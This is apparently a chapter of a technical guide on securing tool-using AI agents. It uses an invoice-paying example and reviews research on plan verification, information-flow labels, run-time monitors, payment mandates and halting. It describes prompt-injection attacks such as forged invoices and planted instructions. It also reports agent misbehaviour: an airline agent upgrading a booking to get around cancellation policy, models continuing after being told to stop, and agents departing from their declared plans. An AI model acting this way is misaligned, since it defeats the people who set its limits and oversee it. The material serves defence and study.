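But a patient attacker can mislead the reviewing model. On AgentLAB, a test in which attackers spread their instructions over many records, attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded in 29.4% of cases, down from 76.3% without any defence. Li, Cao and Xiao attribute some of the failures to the reviewer granting overly broad permissions because the harmful step looked necessary for the task. A model's review may therefore be enough to let an agent read another folder, but a person should decide whether to raise a spending limit.

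The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, reserves that decision for the user. It is an open standard for purchases by agents, and its current version, 0.2, covers purchases made while the user is absent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The protocol calls a signed permission a mandate, and such a purchase works like this:

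1. The agent drafts open mandates, which contain limits instead of a final purchase.
2. An interface that doesn't rely on a language model shows them to the user, who confirms her identity and signs.
3. The agent finds a suitable purchase and signs closed mandates, which state the exact items, shop and price.
4. The shop checks the items against her limits, and the company that provides her payment details checks the payment. Both have to do this with ordinary code.
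5. If either of them can't resolve one of the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase herself.

The available limits include allowed payees, a range for each amount, a total budget, a maximum number of payments and a range of dates. The bookkeeper's four limits would fit this format almost unchanged. She could not use it for her bank transfers yet, because the protocol started with cards and other payments that the shop collects. Support for bank transfers is planned.

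AP2's main advantage is that other companies check the limits, so a fault in the agent's software is less likely to cause a bad payment. It also offers some protection against shops that charge as much as they can, because the spending limits are in the mandate for the payment company, while the shop receives a separate mandate covering the items. A shop that processes its own payments may still see both mandates.

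AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that one permission doesn't lead to two purchases. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore this rule, so the payment company has to keep its own count of purchases made under each permission.

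| System | Who sets the first limits | Who can widen them |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model | A person, or software that always gives the same answer |
| DRIFT | A model | Another model, or the user if that model objects |
| ToolFence | A model | A separate, isolated model |
| AP2 | The user, by signing the agent's draft | The user |
| The laboratory | The researcher, by approving the agent's draft | Nobody, through the interface |

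For the invoice agent, the bookkeeper should approve both the first limits and any increase, and the designer should build the form for an increase from the start. Suppose November brings 43 invoices, and the next payment would take the total past €15,000. The software could ask:

```
Raise the limits for November?

Paid so far:     37 payments, €14,800
Still to pay:    6 invoices, €2,400
                 (all match an order, all accounts on file)

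Payments:        from 40 to 43
Total:           from €15,000 to €17,200
Other limits:    no change
If you refuse:   the six invoices go on your list
```

The new limits are just high enough for the agent to pay the six invoices she can see. The 37 earlier payments still count towards them, because if the increase reset the count, the agent could spend another €17,200.

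## Checking the plan against every possible result before it runs

The software can't detect that November's invoices exceed €15,000 until the agent has read them, but it can find other problems from the plan alone. The invoice plan passes `invoice.account` straight to the payment tool, so it will attempt a payment that breaks the bookkeeper's rule about accounts whenever an invoice names an account that isn't in the records. Software can find this problem before she approves the plan, without needing any account numbers.

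It does so by reasoning about all the values a step could receive. Suppose the plan contains these lines:

```
if invoice.amount <= 1000:
    pay(amount = invoice.amount)
```

Nobody knows the amount yet, but the payment runs only if the condition holds, so every payment made here is at most €1,000. This argument covers every amount an invoice could contain. Computer scientists call this kind of checking static verification. In the earlier notation, it means trying to prove before the run that *T*, the set of traces the plan could produce, lies entirely inside *A*, the set the bookkeeper has approved.

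### Soteria: carrying what is certain from step to step

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verifies plans written by a language model. A plan consists of states, which are stages in the procedure, joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call, before the run moves to the next state. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition on the values collected so far that must be true before the run can take that transition.

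Each tool has a contract. Its precondition states what must be true of the arguments, and its postcondition states what is guaranteed about the result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee that the result includes a confirmation number. Separate policy rules relate several calls to each other, for example by requiring that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

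In the main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's rules include checking that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights, and cancelling only within 24 hours of booking. In simplified form, the model writes this plan:

```
LOOKUP        resv = get_reservation(rid)        then CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs  = hours_since(resv.created)   then CHECK_RULES
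CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                       then DO_CANCEL
              if hrs > 24                        then NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     cancel_reservation(rid)            then DONE
```

The verifier works through the plan with a symbolic state, a description of everything that must be true at that point, whatever the tools return. At `CHECK_RULES`, it includes the promises of the two tools called so far. At `DO_CANCEL`, it also includes `hrs <= 24`, because the run could not have got there otherwise. The verifier updates the symbolic state and tests each call as follows:

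```
K(s) = what must be true on reaching state s
g    = the guard on a transition out of s

after a call to tool a:     K(next) = K(s) and g and a's postcondition
where several paths meet:   K(s)    = K by one path or K by another
before a call to tool a:    K(s) and g must imply a's precondition
```

The last line is the condition that every call must meet. In the invoice plan, the steps before payment establish that an order exists for this supplier and amount, but they don't limit the amount. If the payment tool's precondition is "at most €1,000", the verifier can't prove that it holds, so the plan fails the check. The agent can repair the plan by adding a guard that sends larger invoices to the bookkeeper.

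The verifier also checks that the run cannot get stuck. If the model had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, a reservation made exactly 24 hours ago would satisfy neither guard, and the verifier would reject the plan.

The cancellation plan passes these tests but never checks whether the customer has flown. To catch this, the verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their arguments and results. On the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no earlier call to `no_flown` for the same reservation with the result "true", which the policy rule requires. Soteria therefore rejects the plan before any tool runs and reports the failed rule to the model. The model can try again, up to a fixed limit (eight attempts in the main tests).

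A similar rule would expose the gap in the invoice plan. It could require the agent to look up the supplier in the company's records before each payment and to pay the account that the lookup returned. The original plan has no such lookup. A repaired version would:

```
supplier = find_supplier(name = order.supplier)
if supplier exists:
    pay(to     = supplier.account
        amount = order.amount)
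```

The plan now passes for every account number that could appear on an invoice, because the payment no longer uses any of them. Soteria doesn't accept plans that return to an earlier state, but its language has a `for_each` action for working through a list. It is harder to prove that the payments will stay within the €15,000 total, since nobody knows how many invoices there will be. Unless the plan adds up the payments and tests the sum, software has to enforce the total during the run.

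### What the tests of Soteria measured

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs such as editing files. They compared it with an agent without safeguards, a second model that judged each call, and two systems that checked calls against rules during the run. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell gives Soteria's success rate, followed by that of the best alternative:

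| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0%; 50.0% | 35.1%; 20.2% | 11.6%; 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0%; 36.0% | 45.6%; 38.6% | 16.3%; 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0%; 30.0% | 56.1%; 31.6% | 9.3%; 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0%; 56.0% | 90.4%; 46.5% | 18.6%; 11.6% |

Soteria broke no rules in any task with any model, while every alternative broke rules in at least 7% of tasks. This was mainly due to Soteria's run-time monitor, which tests each call against the rules and blocks it if it would break one. On the airline tasks, static verification alone reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor brought both to zero.

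Verified plans didn't prevent the other violations because Soteria, by default, shows the model its plan as a flowchart but lets the model make other calls. Some plans also ran without passing every check. A designer should not copy this default if a person has approved the plan, since the agent could then do things that person never saw. Soteria also has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls in them.

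The perfect score is also weak evidence that the rules were complete, because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. They corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The higher success rates are more interesting, because extra checks could make an agent less useful. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 made the change in only 57% of the shop tasks that required one. In one case, it gathered everything it needed for an exchange but then transferred the customer to a human. With a verified plan to follow, it always made the change. The gain is less certain for small models. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best alternative averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

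### When a tool breaks its contract

Soteria proves that the plan follows the rules if every tool meets its contract. Suppose `find_supplier` matches similar names and returns the record for Brandt Paints instead of Brandt Paper. The account is in the company's records and the plan has made the required lookup, but the money goes to the wrong supplier.

After each call, Soteria compares the result with the postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the whole run because the proof no longer applies. Aborting is the right response, but it happens after the call has taken effect, so it can't stop a payment tool from sending €4,000 instead of €400.

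The comparison also misses anything that doesn't appear in the result. `find_order` could return the correct order and also email the supplier. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that misleading descriptions were common among tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, and attributed 24.8% of the mismatches to side effects that the description didn't declare. Soteria is exposed to this problem because a model drafts the contracts from the tools' documentation. People then check the drafts, which took a few hours per benchmark, but reading a false description won't reveal what the code does. The designer of the invoice agent should therefore test the payment and lookup tools directly.

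Steps that a language model performs have the weakest contracts. The contract for `model_extracts` can guarantee a result in the format of an account number, but not that the number is the right one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, verify workflows by assuming that each model step can do what its contract requires. Across five models, workflows that passed outperformed those that failed by 11.94% on average, so the check is useful even though the assumption is sometimes false. They also note that a workflow that fails the check may still produce a correct answer.

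### Checking where a value came from

The forged €400 invoice is within every limit on the amount, and without a list of approved accounts, its account number doesn't look wrong either. The problem is that a stranger chose the account number, so the software needs a rule about where account numbers come from.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives such a rule for payments. Whenever the plan calls `send_money`, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. Software can check this before the run because the plan's references show where each value will come from. CaMeLoT treats a value as no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy source, and gives the lowest rating to anything a model has extracted from outside text.

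A model checker then searches all the states the plan can reach for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planning model so the model can repair the plan. Since nobody knows how many times a loop will run, the search allows any number of repetitions, including sequences that could never happen. This can block a safe plan, but it doesn't hide a violation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that model checking becomes impractical as plans grow longer, although the bookkeeper's plan should be short enough to check.

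In CaMeL, as *SPA* describes it, one model writes the plan as code and another, isolated model reads untrusted text. CaMeLoT could check 22 of 28 rules taken from CaMeL before the run. The other six depend on facts that can change, such as who has access to a shared file when the agent uses it, so software has to check them during the run.

### SPA: labels for trust and secrecy

SPA applies information-flow control to the whole plan. In its example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company, Acme, and keep the details. On Tuesday she tells it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The invoice contains an attacker's account number, so even a sensible plan would send the money to the attacker.

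SPA handles each request as follows:

1. A model writes the complete plan in a single call, before any tool runs. It never sees the tools' outputs.
2. Software gives every value a label for secrecy and a label for trust.
3. It follows these labels through the plan. A result is as secret as its most secret input, and only as trusted as its least trusted input.
4. It compares the labels at each tool call with what that tool may receive. If any call fails, it rejects the whole plan and nothing runs.

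Unlike Soteria, SPA gives the model no second attempt. This prevents it from adjusting an unsafe plan until one version gets through.

Stored results keep their labels between requests. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description of the stored invoice, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't affect the new plan. The plan can retrieve the account number, but it is still labeled untrusted, so the software rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted inputs.

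*SPA* reports tests on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. A second version of the benchmark split each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests, so that later requests depended on stored results.

| Test | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One request, without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, without label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
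| Several requests, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the test with several requests, the benchmark counted two runs as successful attacks even though the label check had rejected the plan, so the 0.2% probably overstates the danger.

With single requests, the label checks stopped four attacks out of 949, all against the same banking task, and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. But the attacks in this test were planted instructions, and a model that plans before it reads anything is already hard to attack that way. The labels are more useful against false values in an otherwise correct plan, which the test hardly measured.

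### Why legitimate tasks fail

With label checks on, software rejected about 53% of the plans for single requests. The rejected plans typically passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input, which is all that many agents, including the bookkeeper's, are meant to do.

SPA would reject the original invoice plan because the account number comes from an email. It would also reject the repaired plan, which takes the account number from the company's records. The agent looks up the record by a supplier's name from the email, so the record inherits the email's low trust. SPA would reject even a payment of a fixed amount to a fixed account if it were inside the loop, because the search results determine how many times the loop runs, and every step in the loop inherits the search results' label.

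These rejections have some logic, since anyone who sends an invoice does influence whom the company pays and when. But the bookkeeper accepts that influence as long as the money goes to a real supplier for a real order. A single trust requirement for the whole payment tool can't express that condition.

*SPA* suggests giving each argument its own requirement, or raising a value's trust after an explicit check. For the invoice agent, `to` could be required to come from the supplier's record and `amount` from the order, even if the agent used an email to find them. Someone who sends a false invoice could then cause the company to pay a genuine supplier early, but could not collect the money.

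*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents PACT, a system that checks the provenance of each argument separately. Its guarantee doesn't cover calls to a dangerous tool with trusted values, or harmful text in an argument that is allowed to contain outside text. A designer can also limit how far the labels spread by giving sensitive tools to separate agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that this can reduce the loss of useful work.

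Letting a model decide which untrusted values are acceptable is riskier. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) considers an agent that has to "pay the bill from bills.txt" and finds an account number it has never seen. A model then checks the surrounding text. It allows a number that is just part of the bill and blocks one that comes with an instruction such as "use this account instead". This check lets the agent pay genuine bills, but the paper acknowledges that it won't reliably block a fake invoice that looks real.

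Like allowed lists, provenance rules can accept the wrong supplier's account, because that account also comes from the company's own records. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) addresses such mistakes by requiring both an acceptable source and a value that the user's request authorises. In the repaired invoice plan, looking up the supplier named on the order provides a similar check.

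### FIDES: keeping results out of the model's sight

SPA's planning model can't change its plan after seeing a result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that gives the model more freedom. The model chooses one call at a time, so there is no complete plan to verify. Instead, software checks each call just before it runs.

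FIDES, like its extension Prudentia, keeps untrusted results in variables so that the model's conversation stays trusted. For example, to forward three emails to a colleague, the model calls `read_emails` and then `send_message`, with `#read_emails_0` as the message, without ever seeing the emails' contents.

This works when the same calls are right whatever the data contains. But suppose the user wants a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request. If the model inspects the variable to check, its conversation becomes untrusted and the software blocks the call that creates the event.

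FIDES narrows the question to solve this. An isolated model without tools reads the emails and answers only yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a designer may decide to let the planning model see the answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading.

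The invoice agent could ask "Is this an invoice?" in the same way. But the account number would still come from the email, and hiding it from the planning model doesn't make it correct, so the payment tool needs its own rule for the `to` argument. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used rules that didn't check arguments, so those rules could have allowed a payment to a forged account.

In tests with GPT-4o, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES without rules. They still succeeded against FIDES because the model sometimes inspected the variables. With the rules on, none succeeded against either agent. Enforcing the rules cut the ordinary agent's completion rate on banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES completed 52.5% under the same rules, so hiding results recovered part of the loss. Many of the tasks it failed required following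 instructions in a file, which the agent couldn't do without inspecting the file. Prudentia makes fewer needless inspections, but Kolluri and colleagues found that it takes more turns than FIDES.

### What the check adds to a person's approval

The bookkeeper can't inspect a billion combinations of payments, but she can read a short list of statements that hold for all of them. The approval screen for the repaired plan, with its limit on each payment, might include:

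For every possible result, each payment goes to an account in your records, no payment exceeds €1,000 or the amount on the order, and every invoice is either paid or on your list.

This relies on:
    find_supplier returning the right supplier's record
    find_order returning the right order

Not checked:
    whether the goods arrived
    whether your records are up to date
```

Limits can't guarantee the third statement, because they can block a bad call but can't make a necessary one happen. Nikolaou and colleagues tested their checker on seven deliberately faulty plans for handling a security alert, and it rejected all of them, including one that opened a ticket and never resolved it. A guarantee that something will happen still holds only if the run finishes, so a crash halfway through would leave some invoices neither paid nor listed.

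The software should run the check before the bookkeeper sees the plan, so she doesn't spend time on one that is bound to fail. If she edits the plan, the software should check the new version before running it.

Checking a plan against rules can't establish that the rules express what the person approving it wants. One AI airline agent without safeguards upgraded a customer to business class so that the reservation would qualify for cancellation, a workaround the airline's policy didn't permit. A formal rule written by He and colleagues allows cancellation if a lookup shows a business-class reservation. By itself, that rule would allow the workaround if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade. A person reading the plan would probably wonder why a cancellation began with an upgrade.

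A plan can also obey every rule and fail to do the job, as when an agent avoids paying a forger by paying nobody. In CaMeLoT's tests on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, 22 plans passed the security checks of both CaMeL and CaMeLoT but didn't do what the user had asked. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model would presumably write better plans, but the security checks still wouldn't identify the useless ones.

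Some questions can't be answered from the plan or the records, such as whether Brandt Paper has really changed banks. Instead of rejecting a plan over such a question, the software can let it run and ask the bookkeeper about the one payment. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to browser agents, needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, assuming a user who can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. The proof doesn't protect any payment that breaks the account rule and goes to the bookkeeper instead, so the request should also tell her to phone the supplier on a number that isn't from the invoice.

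## Stopping when the run departs from the plan

A plan that has passed every check protects the bookkeeper only while the run follows it. Agents skip steps, tools fail, and suppliers send unexpected documents. Software outside the model therefore has to compare the run with the approved plan and its stated expectations, and determine which divergences should halt the run.

### Five kinds of divergence

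| Divergence | Example from the invoice run | What software can detect exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool or order | The agent pays an invoice before looking for its purchase order | Any difference, if the plan lists its calls |
| Unexpected value | The search finds 45 invoices instead of about 30 | A value outside a stated range or list |
| Failed step | The bank doesn't answer a payment request | That the step failed, but not always whether it took effect |
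| Unforeseen branch | A supplier sends a credit note, which reduces a bill | A result that fits none of the plan's conditions |
| Rewritten plan | The agent decides to pay the remaining suppliers by card | That the plan has changed |

Software can test an expectation only if somebody has written it precisely. If the plan expects "25 to 35" invoices, software can detect that 36 is outside the range, but "about 30" gives it no limit to check against.

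Other cases need judgement. Suppose a supplier sends a credit note for €400 after a faulty delivery. The note has the supplier's name, its account number and the amount of the order, so `find_order` returns the order and the agent pays the supplier €400, when the supplier owes the company that amount. Every call matches the plan, and only somebody who reads the document will notice that it isn't an invoice. Similarly, software can detect that the agent has rewritten its plan, but whether the new plan is acceptable depends on what the bookkeeper wanted.

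Missing steps, extra steps and steps in the wrong order are different problems, and Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measure them separately. They studied coding agents with a four-phase plan: read the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix it, and test the fix. Each run gets three scores:

```
coverage = planned phases that occurred / planned phases
order    = planned phases that began in the right order / planned phases
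fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + other phases that occurred)
```

An agent that writes tests before it reads the code can cover all four phases, but it scores only 3/4 for order. One that reads the code, changes it and submits the result scores 1/2 for coverage.

Devstral-small went through the planned phases in order but added others, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often left phases out. A rule against extra steps would keep interrupting Devstral-small but rarely affect DeepSeek-V3. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved their results, so reminders are worth using, although they don't enforce the plan.

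None of these scores should trigger a halt by itself. Skipping the confirmation email lowers coverage as much as skipping the search for an order, but only skipping the search could cost the company money. The software should halt when a payment is about to run without a matching order, whatever the overall score.

A designer can use a second model to assess divergences that need judgement. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of model judges, one of which scores how closely an agent's actions follow its plan. On a set of research tasks, the judges agreed with people 73.1% of the time on average. Agreement was higher, at 82.3%, for a data-analysis agent, but that test left out the plan-following judge because the agent's traces didn't show its plan. Because the judges assess finished runs, they could help the bookkeeper review last month's payments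 but couldn't stop a payment before it was made.

### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

Halting on every divergence looks like the safest rule, but how much it disrupts work depends on how often ordinary agents depart from their own plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*

In their main test, a model wrote a plan and then worked through the task as a ReAct agent, choosing one action at a time. It could see the plan, but nothing forced it to follow it. Afterwards, software checked whether the agent had carried out all the checkable steps in the stated order, ignoring any extra actions in between. The researchers ran three recent models, none of them among the most capable, three times each on four benchmarks. The table shows the share of runs that kept to the plan:

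| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Qwen3.6 was much less likely to keep to its longer plans on Mind2Web. It kept to 62.4% of plans with fewer than four steps, 31.5% of those with four or five, 17.9% of those with six or seven, 8.6% of those with eight to ten, and 4.2% of those with more than ten.

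These figures are less precise than they look. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71, and the software agreed with each person about as well as the two agreed with each other. The plans were in ordinary language, so it wasn't always clear whether an action counted as a planned step. A plan that lists exact tool calls and references, like the structured invoice plan, removes most of this doubt.

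Even so, halting on every departure would make ordinary agents nearly unusable for long tasks. It would have stopped about 32% of runs in the best case in the table and 88% in the worst. The true figures would be higher, because the software ignored extra actions. In one household task, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to one countertop and then a second, where it found the mug. The software accepted this, but a strict rule would have halted the run because the agent visited an extra countertop.

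Many of the halts would also have interrupted successful runs. On the household tasks, Qwen3.6 succeeded in 54.0% of runs but kept to its plan in only 23.7%, so in at least three runs in ten it departed from the plan and still succeeded. A bookkeeper who had to handle all these halts would probably start dismissing them without reading them.

The designer can prevent many departures by letting software run the plan, so that the model carries out each step but can't choose the next one. Oota and colleagues tested this with a version of the agent that followed a fixed plan. Its success rate was higher than the ordinary agent's in nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, equal in one, and lower in two, both on WebArena. This suggests that enforcement need not make an agent much worse, but it doesn't prove that enforcement improves results, because the two versions used different plans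 and some of the gaps were small. The invoice plan is well suited to enforcement because it repeats the same few steps.

For the divergences that remain, the software should halt the run if:

- the agent is about to take an irreversible step without a check that the plan puts before it
- a value that the bookkeeper saw in the plan has changed
- the agent wants to change data or contact somebody with a tool that isn't in the plan
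- a result is outside a stated expectation
- a step has failed and may have taken effect.

If the agent only reads something extra that its permissions allow, the software can log this and carry on.

### PlanGuard: an exact match, then a model's judgement

A less rigid approach is to compare calls exactly and let a model decide about some of the mismatches. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe a defence against planted instructions that works like this:

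1. An isolated model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a reference list of the calls it expects, with their arguments.
2. When the agent attempts a call, software looks for it in the reference. If it finds an identical call, it lets the agent proceed.
3. If the tool isn't in the reference at all, the software blocks the call.
4. If the tool is there but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless.

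The last step is necessary because models don't always write the same value the same way. One may write a date as `last_week` and another as `lastweek`.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard against 1,054 attacks on an agent they had told to obey any command in a tool's output. PlanGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 72.8% to zero. Exact comparison alone also stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one part of the test and 38% in the other. Adding the model's judgement reduced these rates to about 1% and 3%.

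PlanGuard gives much less protection to arguments that were unknown when the isolated model wrote the reference. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay November's invoices, the reference can include the payment tool but not the accounts or the amounts. Every payment is then a mismatch, and the software passes all 30 to the second model. That model sees her request, the reference, the proposed payment and the agent's reasoning. Neither her request nor the reference contains the right account number, and the agent took its number from the invoice, so the model has nothing independent to check it against. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation for requests such as "Pay the bill in the email".

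The reference is also a set of calls with no fixed sequence. In the published procedure, an identical call passes every time, so the exact comparison wouldn't detect it if the agent made a planned payment twice or paid before checking the order. A designer who copies this approach should remove each call from the reference once the agent has used it.

### SIEVE: escalating what software cannot settle

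SIEVE, a system that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, describe, handles unknown arguments better because its plan states where each value should come from. Before the run, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected calls. It gives every argument one of three sources:

- a literal, which is a value from the request, such as $50
- a field of an earlier result, such as `invoice.account`
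- the whole output of an earlier step, if nobody can say in advance which part the agent will need.

During the run, software looks up the actual value of each literal or field and compares it with the agent's call. The result is "pass" if the call fits one expected step and all its values match. It is "deviation" if no expected step fits or a value differs. It is "unresolved" if several steps fit or an argument depends on a whole output.

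Calls that pass run immediately. For the others, SIEVE calculates a score between 0 and 1:

```
score =  0.1 × how relevant the agent's reason is to the request
       + 0.7 × a model's estimate of whether the task needs the call
       + 0.1 × how reliable the source is
       + 0.1 × (1 − how risky the tool is)

0.8 or more:           run the call
between 0.5 and 0.8:   ask the user
0.5 or less:           block the call and send the agent a hint
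```

If SIEVE or the user approves a departure, the software adds it to the graph so that later calls can build on it without causing another alarm. Outside data can't change the graph directly.

In the invoice run, SIEVE would catch an agent that extracted one account number and then paid another. But a forged invoice would pass the first check, because the agent did take the number from `invoice.account`. Under the repaired plan, the agent pays the account in the supplier's record, so a pass would be much stronger evidence that the payment went to the right account.

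The score gives too little weight to irreversible harm. SIEVE rates the risk of transferring money at 1.0 and of reading a file at 0.1, but this difference changes the total by only 0.09. A payment with full marks on everything else would score 0.9, and the agent would make it without asking the bookkeeper. For payments, the designer should let the score block a call or trigger a question to the bookkeeper, but never approve a departure from the plan on its own.

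SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94% on 320 attacks from the AgentLure benchmark, and it completed 97.5% of tasks when there was no attack. IPIGuard, which holds the agent more strictly to a graph of calls, let 2.81% of attacks succeed but completed just 42.5% of the tasks without attacks. A model played the user in these tests and saw only the original request, so they don't measure how well people would answer SIEVE's questions.

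All 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE did so because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an email, calendar event or similar source, and the attacker had replaced the genuine instructions entirely. In one case, the agent followed a meeting's "action item" and shared a budget file with an outsider. Liang and colleagues conclude that nothing in such a run distinguishes the false instructions from real ones, and that even the user might not recognise them as false. The forged invoice presents the same problem.

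### Checking a rewritten plan against the approved task

Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* that when an agent rewrites its plan halfway through, it isn't enough to check that the bookkeeper permitted each new step. In their example, an agent investigates why a new software version failed to go live. The agent may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct users to the selected version, but it must not direct users to a version that nobody has reviewed.

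```
safe:     select unreviewed version → record review → direct users to it
unsafe:   select unreviewed version → direct users to it
```

Every step in both traces is on the permitted list, and both end with the same step. Software that checks only the current step has to treat the two alike, so it will either allow the unsafe run or block the safe one. To get both right, it has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

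Zhu and Wang therefore have a person approve a structured description of the task before the run. It contains the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes, the resources the agent may use, any outstanding duties, and the conditions for finishing. The agent can rewrite its plan, but software checks the new version against this description before any of it runs. The software ignores the agent's own explanation of why the change is reasonable. In simplified form, the central condition is:

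```
t = the actions already completed
K = every sequence of actions the new plan allows from here
L = every sequence the approved task permits

for every u in K:   t followed by u must be in L
```

Suppose the approved task permits one payment per order, and the agent has made 12 payments when it rewrites its plan to start again from the first invoice. The software rejects the new plan because it would pay those 12 orders a second time, although the same plan would be acceptable if no payments had been made.

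The check has four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The new plan meets every condition | It replaces the old one |
| Deny | The software has found a violation | The old plan stays in place |
| Indeterminate | The software can't decide | The new plan can't run |
| Reauthorize | The rules or relevant facts have changed since the last check | The run pauses until the software has checked the plan against the current ones |

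The software also checks each action again just before it runs, in case something has changed since it allowed the plan.

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 48 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair started with the same task and tools, but the agent kept to the task in one and drifted from it in the other. All 48 agents that kept to the task finished. The software denied 43 of the drifted cases and sent the other five for reauthorization, and none reached a forbidden outcome. A simple list of permitted actions let 33 of the drifted cases reach a forbidden outcome.

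A stronger alternative checked the full history and all the remaining steps. It prevented every forbidden outcome but let 11 drifted cases through. Five used resources outside the task, five relied on an outdated authorization, and one combined several subtasks without the required evidence. A correct sequence of actions is therefore not enough if the agent acts on the wrong customer's account or under outdated rules.

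The cases are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it would catch most drift in practice. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases to fit the software's vocabulary, and the 48 pairs had only 25 distinct structures. The method also works only where somebody can describe the task with a finite set of actions, facts and rules. It can't check whether a new plan is faithful to a request such as "sort out the returned payment". A model may translate the request into a structured description, but a person has to approve the translation.

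The published version accepts at most 256 possible sequences per goal, each with up to 64 actions. The original invoice plan allows far more combinations of payments, so the software would return "indeterminate". If the agent reads all the invoices first and presents one list, the plan becomes a single sequence of 30 payments, 30 emails and one final report, which fits at 61 actions. A month with 32 invoices would need 65, so a larger company would need a more efficient checker.

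### What a halt must do

A designer can't rely on the agent to stop itself. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless job of checking a server's health and told them to stop after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. When the order to stop appeared in a command's output, they didn't mention it. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job, running about two and a half more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

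Munirathinam then put an interceptor around the agent, ordinary software that reads every tool result and ends the run as soon as it finds the order to stop. Across six models, it ended all 120 runs that contained the order and none of the 60 that didn't. Without the interceptor, when the same models had only the request, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs and made 195 further calls.

Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may obey more often. The interceptor's perfect score is also unsurprising, because the model can't override the interceptor. That is why a halt belongs outside the model. For payments, the software should also be able to hold a call before it runs, as Soteria's monitor does, because an interceptor that waits for the result would let the first bad payment through. The software also has to control every route to the bank, or the agent could continue through another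 program.

The software must also stop at a safe point. If it cuts the connection while the bank is processing a payment, nobody will know whether the money has left. It should block new calls immediately but wait for an answer to the current one, up to a time limit. Under the rules that accompany Munirathinam's stop signal, an agent may take only the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, and may not continue just because its work is unfinished.

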